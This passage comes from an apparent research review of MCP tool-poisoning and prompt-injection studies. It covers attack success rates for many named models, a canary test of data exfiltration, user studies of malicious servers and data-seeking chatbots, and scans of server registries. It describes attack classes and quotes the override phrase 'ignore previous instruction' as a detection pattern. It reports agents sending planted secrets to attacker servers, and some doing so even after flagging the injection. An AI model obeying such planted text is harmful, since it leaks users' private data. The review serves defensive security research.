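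The disclosures contain much less information about how often the attacks work. Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed, and Pearcy says only that responses varied. All three companies sell security products or services, and Invariant Labs recommends its own in the same post. A company has more reason to publish an attack that worked than one the model ignored, though this does not make the demonstrations wrong.

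Results from one application may not carry over to another. In November 2025 Huang and colleagues tried four attacks, including a close copy of the Invariant Labs calculator, on seven client applications. Most of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, but outcomes differed even among those using the same model. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious content. Claude Desktop and the coding assistant Cline displayed every argument before a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. The WhatsApp demonstration had exploited the same weakness in Cursor seven months earlier.

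Models have changed even more than applications. Pearcy's results are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits do not specify model versions in their written accounts. A newer model might refuse to read a private key for a calculator but still fill in a plausible field about the user, because the second request looks much more like ordinary work. Testing this requires repeated trials on named models that count both failures and successes.

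## How often models obey malicious descriptions in experiments

Researchers test many models on the same malicious descriptions and usually report the attack success rate, the share of valid test runs in which the model followed the malicious instructions. The standard for success varies by study, and changing it can change the measured rate several-fold.

### Poisoned descriptions on real servers

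*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large measurement. It covered 45 working MCP servers with 353 tools and used 1,348 test cases, each pairing an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. The researchers placed the poisoned tool's description among those of the server's legitimate tools, gave the model the request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to use a legitimate tool for the harmful purpose, such as reading a private file, whether or not the action was completed.

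The study tested 20 agent configurations built from 16 models. Four of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. The average attack success rate was 36.5%, with a range from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed one detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7% of cases.

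The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious text. In nearly a fifth of the failures, the model was misled but called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues did not count these cases as successful attacks because a user could notice them more easily.

### Real tools and unnecessary questions

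*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, by running the tools in 2,000 attack cases of 12 types. For most types, the researchers checked the test machine afterwards to see whether the agent had, for example, altered a file. The average attack success rate was 40.4%.

For one of the 12 types, the researchers took legitimate tools, such as a search for medical papers, and added an argument for information the tool didn't need. On average, models filled in this argument 76.5% of the time, the highest rate for any type. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 36.3% of cases, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B both did so in 98.8%.

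However, the argument was only for the name of the model in use, which few users would mind disclosing. The agent also had no honest version of the tool to choose instead. When both versions were available and the malicious one was described as superior, the average fell to 42.5%. The 76.5% therefore shows how readily models fill in an unnecessary field, and they might respond differently to a field for a diagnosis. Li and Xu found that models do volunteer personal data to honest tools, with about 3.7 unnecessary sensitive items per unprotected call.

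Zhang and colleagues also compared commands in tool descriptions with commands in tool results. On average, models obeyed 20.2% of the commands in descriptions, compared with 45.7% and 39.2% for two kinds of malicious result. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, obeying 48.9% of the commands in descriptions but only 0.3% and 1.3% of those in results. Invariant Labs had suggested that models may give descriptions more authority than results, which fits GPT-5 but not the average model in this test. Training a model to distrust tool results apparently doesn't always make it distrust tool descriptions.

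Most tasks in both benchmarks were short. *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) covers longer ones, in which an agent may need several steps and several servers to analyse a company's finances or manage a code repository. Across its 245 cases, attack success rates for the 13 models ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. About three quarters of the cases involved a malicious server, and the rest involved the application or the user's own input. Descriptions that redirected the model to a different tool succeeded in 70.6% of cases, while other kinds of tool poisoning succeeded in 19.1% on average. Under attack, no model completed more than 21.2% of the users' tasks.

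### A planted secret and a monitored server

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), of the software company Dynatrace, tested whether data actually leaves the machine during an attack and whether agent frameworks do anything to prevent it. An agent framework is a software library for building agents, and it passes tool descriptions from the server to the model. They tested eleven frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, and used a direct connection through OpenAI's API as a baseline. They ran each of these 12 set-ups with every combination of 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, 9,720 combinations in all, on 22–24 July 2026.

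A run went as follows:

1. The researchers put a file containing an invented secret, a unique string of characters, in a folder the agent could read.
2. They connected the agent to an honest server, with five tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tool descriptions or other malicious text.
3. They gave the agent an ordinary request.
4. A monitored receiving server, which stood in for the attacker's, logged every request that reached it. Security researchers call this kind of trap a canary.
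5. A program searched the log and the agent's tool calls for the secret and the receiving server's address.

If the secret appeared in the log, the agent had sent it, regardless of what it told the user. Shaikh and Montaruli also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and ran the whole set twice. The overall rate differed by 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome both times.

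### From 2,113 successes to 255 verified thefts

The researchers skipped 268 of the 9,720 combinations, mostly because some frameworks did not support GPT-5.5, and another 237 ended in errors. Of the remaining 9,215 valid runs, 2,113 (22.9%) were successful attacks, though some of these successes are stronger evidence than others.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
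|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the receiving server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the receiving server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a tool call the attack had asked for, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| All successes | 2,113 | 100% | 22.9% |

The 12.1% in the paper's abstract is a share of the successes. Verified theft occurred in about one in 36 of all valid runs.

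The true rate of harm probably lies between 2.8% and 22.9%. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the third row, the agent put the receiving server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. In the test, those tools only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer, but a real attacker would run the malicious server and so would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent opened the planted file, which is a warning sign, but sent no data over the network.

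The 237 errors make little difference to the overall rate, which is 22.4% if they all count as failed attacks and 24.9% if they all count as successes.

### Differences between models and frameworks

The choice of model mattered most. Amazon Nova Pro obeyed in 245 of 493 valid runs (49.7%), GPT-5.5 in 12.4%, and Claude Fable 5 in 2 of 465 (0.4%).

Fable 5's rate depends on how errors are counted. It had 68 errors in just two frameworks, CrewAI and Pydantic AI, where the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced anything. Counting these errors as failed attacks leaves the rate at 0.4%, while counting them as successes raises it to 13.5%. The higher figure is hard to defend as a measure of obedience, because a blocked request sends no secret. But the filter also stopped the user's legitimate task. Shaikh and Montaruli did not run the tasks without poisoned descriptions,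 so it is unclear whether the filter was reacting to the attack.

The same gap makes other low scores hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 obeyed in 3.6% of runs and Gemma 3 27B in 4.1%. They may have resisted the malicious text, or they may have used tools so poorly in these set-ups that they would have failed the user's task too. A test without an attack would distinguish these explanations.

For some models, the transcripts contain better evidence of resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, and obeyed in 8 of 530 runs. Wang and colleagues' 2025 results showed no refusals on this scale. However, Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed in 10 runs, and in 4 of them it made the harmful call after identifying the text as a prompt injection. An application that looks for such warnings in a model's output would have to stop the call as well as record the warning.

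The frameworks made less difference. None deliberately checked tool descriptions, and nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Rates were lower for AG2 (4.6%), which rarely completed the outgoing request, and Pydantic AI (16.6%), which rejects tools with duplicate names. According to the researchers, smolagents had a higher rate (34.4%) because it presents tools to the model as program code.

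Individual models' rates varied more between set-ups than these averages did. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups, and the median model's by 10.2. A developer who tests a model in one framework therefore cannot assume the result will hold in another.

The study's highest rate for any class of attack was 51.9%, or 108 of 208 runs, for "parameter binding". Shaikh and Montaruli link this class to argument injection, a general software weakness in which an attacker controls part of what a program passes to a command. The class probably consists of a single scenario, since 12 set-ups and 18 models make 216 combinations, and 208 of them gave valid results. If so, the 51.9% measures how often a range of models obeyed one text, not a general rate for malicious argument descriptions, and a second scenario could have scored much lower. The class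 for direct tool poisoning has a rate of 27.2% across 26 scenarios, so its rate depends less on any single text.

### Do more capable models obey more often?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because these attacks exploit the models' skill at following instructions. Their main evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where turning on the reasoning mode raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at all four model sizes. Size had a much less regular effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

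Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack and also had the highest attack success rate, 60.9%. But GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks, and its attack success rate was below average at 37.2%. *MCP-SafetyBench* reports that, across 13 models, those that completed more tasks tended to resist fewer attacks. The correlation was moderate (r = −0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1) and leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Reasoning models as a group did no worse than others in that benchmark, although comparing different models is a weaker test than switching reasoning on and off in the same model.

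Part of the pattern may come from how the tests work. To obey a malicious description, a model has to find the right tool, fill in its arguments and sometimes carry out several steps in order. A weak model may try to obey and fail. As models improve, they fail less often at these steps, so attacks succeed more often unless developers also train the models to recognise them.

Results for two model families in the July 2026 tests by Shaikh and Montaruli point in opposite directions.

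| Developer | Model | Successful attacks / valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 14B | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
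| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |

More capable models are not always more likely to obey malicious text. Anthropic's newer models obeyed far less often than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 obeyed twice as often as its predecessor and more often than the much smaller Ministral 3. The researchers think the most likely explanation is each company's investment in safety training, though they did not observe that training. They also mention differences in how models process text, and that some models may have been exposed to similar attacks during training, since several of the techniques had been public for more than a year.

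In a smaller comparison between generations, newer models resisted some misleading tool descriptions better than older models did, and others worse. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports tests of five kinds of misleading description in a related system that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Three kinds misled GPT-5.4 less often than GPT-4o, one misled it slightly more often, and the fifth misled neither model. Two kinds misled Claude Opus 4.6 less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for another the rate rose from 30% to 50%. Attacks that relied only on the presence of a malicious tool still succeeded almost every time.

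Training models to resist impersonation may be harder than training them not to obey malicious commands. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models against 25 types of attack, keeping the rest of the agent the same. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.7, at 44.3% overall, and it never obeyed descriptions that told it to alter the user's inputs. But attacks using a look-alike server succeeded against it in all 15 runs, and those using a look-alike tool succeeded in 9 of 15. Across all nine models, look-alike servers succeeded 94.8% of the time and look-alike tools 58.5%.

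### Why rates from different studies cannot be ranked together

The table gives overall attack success rates for models that appear in more than one study.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *MCP-SafetyBench* | Birhan and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | – | – | – | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 30.3% | 45.3% | – | – |
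| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.5% | 31.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 37.2% | 37.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | – | 67.5% | 12.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks like one of the most vulnerable models in the first column and one of the safest in the last. GPT-5.5's rate is more than five times as high in one study as in the other. Even the close agreement on GPT-5 may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different attacks. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of 32 cases, reports even higher rates for Claude Sonnet 4, between 82% and 98% for command execution, code injection and leaks of sensitive information.

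The mix of attacks explains much of this. Birhan and colleagues include attacks on the network connection and on the application, which the model may never see. One of these, which reroutes the connection to another destination, succeeded every time with every model. Such attacks raise GPT-5.5's average but are not evidence of how it reads tool descriptions.

Like "shadowing", "tool poisoning" refers to different attacks in different studies. *COPEX* uses it for a tool that returns false validation results, not for one whose description contains instructions.

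The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are scored. Birhan and colleagues scored six attacks in two ways, first by looking for specific events in the record and then by having a language model judge whether each attack achieved its aim. The average success rate across four models was 76.7% by the first method and 83.3% by the second. For Grok 4.3, the two methods differed by 13.3 percentage points. In another check, two language models that judged the same runs agreed on only 84.2% of them.

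Rates within one study are easier to compare because every model faces the same attacks under the same rules, but the ranking may change with a different set of attacks. In *COPEX*, Gemini 3.1 obeyed every description that told it to alter the user's inputs, but Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 did worse than Gemini in a different test, where the malicious instructions were hidden in files.

### Known attacks, short tasks and missing prompt templates

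Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same 45 scenarios, which mostly build on published techniques. An attacker could try many versions against one model and keep whichever worked, so a low rate of obedience on a fixed set does not guarantee safety against such an attacker. Four of the scenarios mention a particular channel, such as server notifications, but they test only whether the model accepts a claim about the channel and do not use the channel itself.

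Each run began with a single user request, and nobody approved or refused the agents' tool calls. A careful user might have stopped some of the attacks, but a long conversation could contain more private information and give a malicious server more opportunities to request it. The researchers verified only data theft, so their results provide little evidence about other harms, such as corrupted files.

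The results also become outdated quickly. Developers have since released newer models than Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Eight of the study's 18 model identifiers do not specify a dated version, so repeating the tests with the same identifiers could test different models.

None of the results, including the 0.4% for Fable 5, cover prompt templates. Shaikh and Montaruli list them as a class of attack but could not test them, because the frameworks offered no way to use a server's templates. A model that resists a command in a tool description might obey the same command in a finished template message, because that message can reach the model labelled as the user's own words.

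In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided attacks by malicious servers into 12 categories, three of which involve prompt templates, and built a test server for each category. In one of the three, the message produced from the template distorts what the user wanted, and researchers could measure whether a model obeys it in much the same way as they do for tools. In another, the server runs harmful code as soon as the user selects the template, without involving the model.

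The remaining category covers false template names and argument descriptions that encourage people to disclose more than necessary. Zhao and colleagues note that the target here is "not the LLM, but the human user". A model's attack success rate therefore cannot measure the risk.

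## What experiments with people have shown

Two studies from 2025 offer the closest evidence of how people respond to malicious servers and to software that asks for too much information. In one, 20 people chose MCP servers from a mock directory. In the other, 502 people talked to chatbots, most of which the researchers set up to collect personal data. Neither study tested the argument descriptions in prompt templates.

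### Choosing servers from a mock directory

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, built a website that imitated the public directories where people find MCP servers. It listed 13 servers for jobs such as managing documents or automating a browser, each with a description, source code and set-up instructions. (The paper's introduction implies 12 servers, but its method section gives 13.) Four of them were malicious, one for each of these attacks:

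- tool poisoning
- text in one tool about another, which the researchers call a "puppet attack"
- change after approval
- an honest-looking tool that fetches malicious content from an outside website.

All four servers looked legitimate but contained subtle signs of their malicious purpose. The tool poisoning server, for example, was a weather service with a hidden function for stealing API keys.

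The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and research institutes, then asked them to suggest others. Most were students, researchers or developers. Six had a security role, 18 had some familiarity with MCP, and two had no experience in software or AI. Each session began with a briefing on agents and MCP, in which the researchers explained that the website was a simulation.

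For the first task, participants picked servers for a travel-planning agent without being warned that some were malicious. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants (75%) chose at least one malicious server. Picking three of the 13 servers at random would include a malicious one about 71% of the time. The result shows that participants did not manage to avoid malicious servers, but not that the malicious descriptions were especially attractive. The comparison with random choice is rough, because some servers were probably more useful for travel than others and the paper does not report how often participants chose each one.

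The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person, a developer with a security role and more than five years' experience, found all four. Eight of the 20 participants found none. The average was 1.15, while a person who marked four servers at random would find 1.23 on average. It is unclear whether the group did better than guessing, because some participants may have marked fewer than four and the paper does not report how many servers they wrongly marked as malicious. The six people with security roles found 2.2 on average and the other 14 found 0.7, so security experience seems to have helped, although one of the six found none.

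Finally, the researchers told participants which servers were malicious and asked how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four. Of the 12 people who had found at least one malicious server, five correctly explained tool poisoning and the puppet attack, three explained the malicious outside content, and one explained the change after approval. The last may be hardest to recognise because the server can look harmless before it changes.

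### What participants looked at

In interviews afterwards, one participant told Song and colleagues, "I focus more on the functional implementation of these servers." When searching for malicious servers, 14 of the 20 participants relied mainly on the source code, looking for file operations, outside communication and deliberately obscured code. Others used the publisher's details, the description or the set-up instructions. Nineteen participants had little confidence in their answers.

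Even participants with security or development experience paid little attention to tool descriptions as a possible way to attack. Three had a language model examine the code, and it found suspicious functions in two of the attacks. But one of the three said that models mistook the malicious text in the puppet attack for a legitimate tool description. A reviewer who checks only what the code does would also miss this attack, because it is in the description's text.

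At least 14 participants said that star ratings, verification badges and a directory's security assurances made them more trusting and less watchful. Impersonators could exploit this trust, though the study did not vary these signals to measure their effect. Nine participants said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

The sample was small. Of the 20 participants, 15 chose a malicious server, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 53% to 89%. The interval also assumes a random sample, which this was not. Song and colleagues expect ordinary users to be more vulnerable because they depend more on descriptions. This is plausible, but the participants knew they would not use the servers for real, so they had less reason to be careful than someone connecting their own email. The study also did not measure what people would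 type into a server's fields after choosing it.

### Chatbots that ask for personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran a randomized trial that measured what people typed. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They first told participants only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards they explained the full purpose and let anyone withdraw their data. They analysed data from 502 of the 600 people who completed the survey, excluding those who failed attention checks, barely used the chatbot or gave the same answer throughout.

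Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots about any topic they liked and then rated the experience. Each chatbot combined one of four sets of instructions with one of three open models: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct. The researchers chose these models after comparing their replies with those of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The table shows how the four types of chatbot differed and how people responded.

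| Type | Behaviour the researchers specified | Personal information disclosed | Participants' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary conversation | Close to none | Low privacy risk |
| Direct | Ask for personal information in every reply | Most, level with user-benefit | Higher risk than benign or reciprocal; less trusted than both |
| User-benefit | Help with the request, then ask | Most, level with direct | Higher risk than benign or reciprocal; less trusted than benign |
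| Reciprocal | Help, show empathy, share stories and promise confidentiality, then ask | Less than direct or user-benefit, more than benign | Lowest risk of the three data-seeking types; trusted about as much as benign |

The researchers measured disclosure with NuExtract, a language model that extracts specified kinds of information from text. It searched each conversation for 103 categories of personal data and counted the items. One researcher also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed closely with NuExtract's (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82).

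Counting the items people disclosed does not measure harm, because a hobby counts as much as a diagnosis. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions or income less often.

### Asking and persuading

All three data-seeking types obtained significantly more information than the benign chatbots, probably in large part because they asked for personal data more often. The benign chatbots rarely requested it in 85% of their conversations, while the data-seeking types all requested it often and at similar rates. The trial shows that many people answer when a chatbot asks, but comparing the data-seeking types with the benign group cannot separate the effect of asking from the effect of the persuasion around it.

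Comparing the data-seeking types with each other shows more about persuasion. Chatbots that helped the user first got no more information than those that asked directly. This may be because 54% of the direct chatbots also helped first, without being told to. The reciprocal chatbots, which used empathy and reassurance, got less information, but people found their questions more relevant and better justified. One participant in the reciprocal group felt "comfortable enough to share more information about my concerns".

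People also gave more false answers to the direct and user-benefit chatbots. Zhan and colleagues checked participants' answers against details they had already given Prolific. They confirmed 40 cases among people who admitted giving false data. Of these, 33 involved a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four a reciprocal one and three a benign one. Several of these people concealed facts the researchers could already see, which suggests they were reacting to the chatbot rather than the university behind it.

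Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal strategy the most effective because it combined substantial disclosure with low suspicion and more truthful answers. Some press reports presented this as a finding about quantity. Desmarais (2025), in *‘Malicious’ AI chatbots want to trick people into revealing private information*, reported for Euronews that the empathetic chatbots extracted the most information, but by the paper's counts they extracted the least of the three data-seeking types.

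José Such, one of the researchers, explained in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Beware of IA chatbots!* (2025) that users recognise some strategies as strange but follow a sociable conversation naturally. The average ratings support this, though a minority of participants found the reciprocal chatbots' shared stories artificial.

### The "12.5 times" figure

The best-known number from the trial comes from King's College London's press release of 14 August 2025, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information*, which says malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. The release does not specify what the figure compares. The number does not appear in the text of the paper, Zhan and colleagues' conference slides or the Valencia university's release a month earlier.

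The 12.5 figure most likely compares one of the data-seeking groups with a benign group, since "up to" suggests the largest of several ratios. But the paper shows the totals for each strategy in a box plot without listing averages, so readers cannot tell which groups or which kind of average produced the figure.

Even if the calculation is correct, the ratio is a poor guide to how much data people disclosed. The benign groups disclosed almost nothing, and dividing by a number close to zero makes the ratio large and unstable. A ratio of 12.5 would mean 12 or 13 items if people disclosed one item on average to a benign chatbot, but only about six if they disclosed half an item. The ratio also depends on the benign chatbots having seldom asked for data, so it does not estimate how much more a person would type into a field with a misleading description than into the same field with an honest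 one.

### An optional form

An appendix to the paper by Zhan and colleagues describes a test of something closer to a prompt template. The researchers recruited 50 new people and showed them a form before a promised conversation with a chatbot. They offered a more personal experience in return for details about the user. The form had 14 fields, such as age, income and religion, and an open question about anything else that might help. People could fill in as much as they liked or continue without filling it in.

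Twelve of the 50 people (24%) gave some information. Four gave false details, including all three who filled in every field. Only three people answered the open question, for example by saying they liked country music. By comparison, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit chatbot based on the largest model, and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal one.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that forms are less dangerous than conversations, because several things differed at once. The researchers ran the form test separately and did not randomly assign people to a form or a chatbot. They compared the form with only the two most successful chatbots. The form also had a button to skip it, whereas people in a conversation had to ignore a question or refuse to answer.

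The paper makes an especially uneven comparison between the share of people who completed the whole form (6%) and the share of questions that people answered in the two chatbot groups (84% and 88%). Someone who filled in 13 of the 14 factual fields would count as a failure by the form measure but as highly responsive by the chatbot measure.

People were more forthcoming in another study, described in Computer Weekly's *Web surfers keen to compromise own privacy, study finds*, in which they filled in optional parts of a web form. Many said they gave the extra details out of habit, and some could not remember entering them. Habit may matter more for a template that looks routine than for a form that first asks whether the user wants to share anything.

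### From a conversation to a single field

The trial gives some reason to expect that users would reveal their medical condition if the pharmacy template from the earlier example simply asked for it. People told the direct chatbots a great deal even though these chatbots showed no empathy, and many did so while considering the questions excessive.

The template may also have an advantage over the direct chatbots, because a question about a medical condition seems relevant to a medicine reminder. Participants who thought a chatbot's questions were irrelevant often gave false answers. However, the trial did not vary relevance on its own, so its results don't establish how much a good reason for asking would add. Malheiros, Preibusch and Sasse tested relevance more directly in *Fairly truthful*, a field experiment on how the effort, fairness, relevance and sensitivity of a request affect disclosure,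 but it predates AI agents.

Other findings depend on a conversation, in which a chatbot can follow up on an answer, return to a question and adjust its tone. One participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice and, after questions about how the couple had met, revealed that a parent opposed the relationship. A template field collects one answer and cannot ask the questions that draw out a story like this. In *Chatbot Confessions*, an analysis of conversations that users had shared through links, 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation, whereas a person can fill in a template field before any conversation has begun.

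Another difference is that users came to trust the reciprocal chatbots during the conversation, whereas they trust a template from the start if they recognise the name of the tool or the company. The trial's chatbots had no familiar brand, so the trial provides little evidence about impersonation. A template field may also be required, in which case someone who wants the reminder has to type something, though it could be false or vague.

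The chatbot results would apply more directly if a server's text led the model to question the user. A filled-in prompt template or a tool description could in principle do this. But in the trial, the researchers wrote the chatbot's standing instructions, which models generally give more authority than text from a server. Separate tests would be needed to find out whether current models would carry out such a request from a server, and for how long.

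### The missing experiment

Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment that varies the description of a template field or tool argument and measures what users enter. But a company may have run one without publishing it, or researchers in another field may have described one in different terms.

The studies of AI agents closest to this topic are about permission. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), researchers asked people 20 questions about sharing data with tools, and five of the questions included data the tool did not need. Participants stated a preference but did not enter the data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 simulated actions. The researchers showed everyone the same descriptions and varied which actions required approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)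 uses interviews and a survey of software practitioners to examine how they make decisions about permission.

Outside agent research, experimenters have varied how they ask for private information. In *Disclosure decisions* (2026), 1,276 people answered up to 18 questions on subjects such as drug use. The experiment used 27 combinations of reciprocity, comparisons with other people and question order. Participants could withhold answers, so it measured actual disclosure. But the questions came from a questionnaire, and the experiment did not test how people respond when a supplier explains why a tool needs the information.

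A direct test would give everyone the same template and task, randomly assign an honest or a misleading field description, and record what people enter. It would also have to vary whether the field is required and whether people know the supplier, since either could matter more than the wording. If 24% of people disclosed something under the honest description, as in the form test, about 130 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. The ethics would be harder than recruiting enough people, because participants would have to believe the request while the researchers protected whatever they typed. Zhan and colleagues handled this by running their chatbots on university machines and explaining the purpose afterwards, and the same approach would work for a template.

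## Malicious servers found in registries and in reported incidents

Since 2025, researchers have searched public registries of MCP servers for signs of fraud. Very few tool descriptions there resemble the published attacks. Inaccurate documentation and careless code are far more common, and several published rates measure these problems instead of malice. The best-documented attack on real users, in September 2025, used a counterfeit email server that had ordinary tool descriptions and did its damage through its code.

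### Searches for suspicious wording

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. For four of the registries, they also downloaded the servers' code and extracted 31,058 tools. Their program then searched the descriptions for phrases similar to "ignore previous instruction" and for labels that strongly attract a model's attention, and it flagged 18 servers.

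Li and Gao found that most of the 18 flagged descriptions were demonstrations, including a set of deliberately vulnerable servers for teaching. Five came from developers who had told the model to use another tool, apparently without meaning harm. One of these, the description of a tool for listing emails, contained an instruction to use a second tool to remove an email from the inbox. Li and Gao consider this risky because an application could confuse the second tool with another server's tool of the same name. They do not describe any of the 18 as an attack on users.

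The 18 cases amount to about 0.06% of the tools. This rate is rough because it divides servers by tools and the same server can appear in more than one registry.

A year later, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026. The scanner looked for descriptions with orders to override earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read credential files first, and found none. Kraishan calculates with 95% confidence that at most 0.027% of servers contain poisoning of this obvious kind.

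That limit may be too low because the patterns apply to tool definitions, which the scanner recovered from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.09% for those 4,238. Kraishan acknowledges that the patterns could also miss disguised wording.

Two other searches produced much higher rates. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, report that 5.5% of servers "exhibit MCP-specific tool poisoning". They worked from a dataset of 1,899 open-source servers (343 from the official collection, the rest from GitHub) and used mcp-scan, a scanner that Invariant Labs built for MCP. An alert from the scanner means that a description resembles an attack, but doesn't establish that the developer intended one. Li and Gao's results show how often the resemblance has an innocent explanation.

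For *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), the malware-analysis service VirusTotal used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge intent from the code of 17,845 likely MCP projects. The model marked 1,408 of them (7.9%) as probably malicious by design. VirusTotal manually checked some of these and found researchers' demonstrations and many tiny example programs that lacked basic security features. The model had often classified these flaws as deliberate because they were so serious. VirusTotal does not report how many of the 1,408 were really malicious, so the 7.9% is only the share of projects that the model flagged.

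### Descriptions that do not match the code

A tool description can be false without containing suspicious wording. Two 2026 studies compared servers' documentation with what their code does.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, analysed 10,240 servers. Their program traced which functions in the code call each other, used a language model to summarise both the code's behaviour and the behaviour described in the project's documents, and measured how similar the two summaries were. For 1,393 servers (13.6%), the documents covered less than 80% of the code's functions. The documents for one brokerage server omitted the functions that place and cancel orders.

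The documents in this study were files such as the README, the introductory page people see before installing the software. A model reads the separate description of each tool, which may be more complete. Some of the 1,393 servers may therefore mislead people but not the model.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with the tools' code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool with a description, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the two answers conflicted, a third query decided the result. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9% of the total), and 35.0% of the servers had at least one mismatched tool.

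Shi and colleagues then checked 400 results by hand, 200 flagged as mismatches and 200 not. Eight of the flagged tools had accurate descriptions, and five of the unflagged tools had inaccurate ones. If these error rates hold for all 17,030 tools that had a description, about 1,830 of the flagged mismatches were real and the program missed about 380 more, so close to 13% of these tools had inaccurate descriptions.

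Most of the mismatches look like poor maintenance. The most common type, 35.4% of cases, was a description that promised something the code could not do. One tool described as a weather forecast looked up exchange rates. Outdated documentation or a copied template would explain such a mismatch just as well as fraud, and Shi and colleagues deliberately counted mismatches regardless of the developer's intent.

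About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, which can harm users even if the developer is honest. For instance, one tool was described as converting local PDF files but uploaded them to an outside service, so a user who converted a confidential contract would lose control of it. The model cannot warn the user because it receives only the tool's description.

The 13.6% and 35.0% figures are compatible. Li, Ma and their co-authors ignored documented features that were missing from the code, since these did not suggest hidden behaviour. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method and tested it on 197 confirmed mismatches, it detected 90 of them.

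### Flaws that outsiders could exploit

Other surveys look for vulnerable code, meaning mistakes that let an outsider misuse an honest developer's server. Hasan and colleagues found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers, most often exposed credentials. Li and Gao flagged 833 servers as vulnerable, checked 41 by hand, and confirmed 37.

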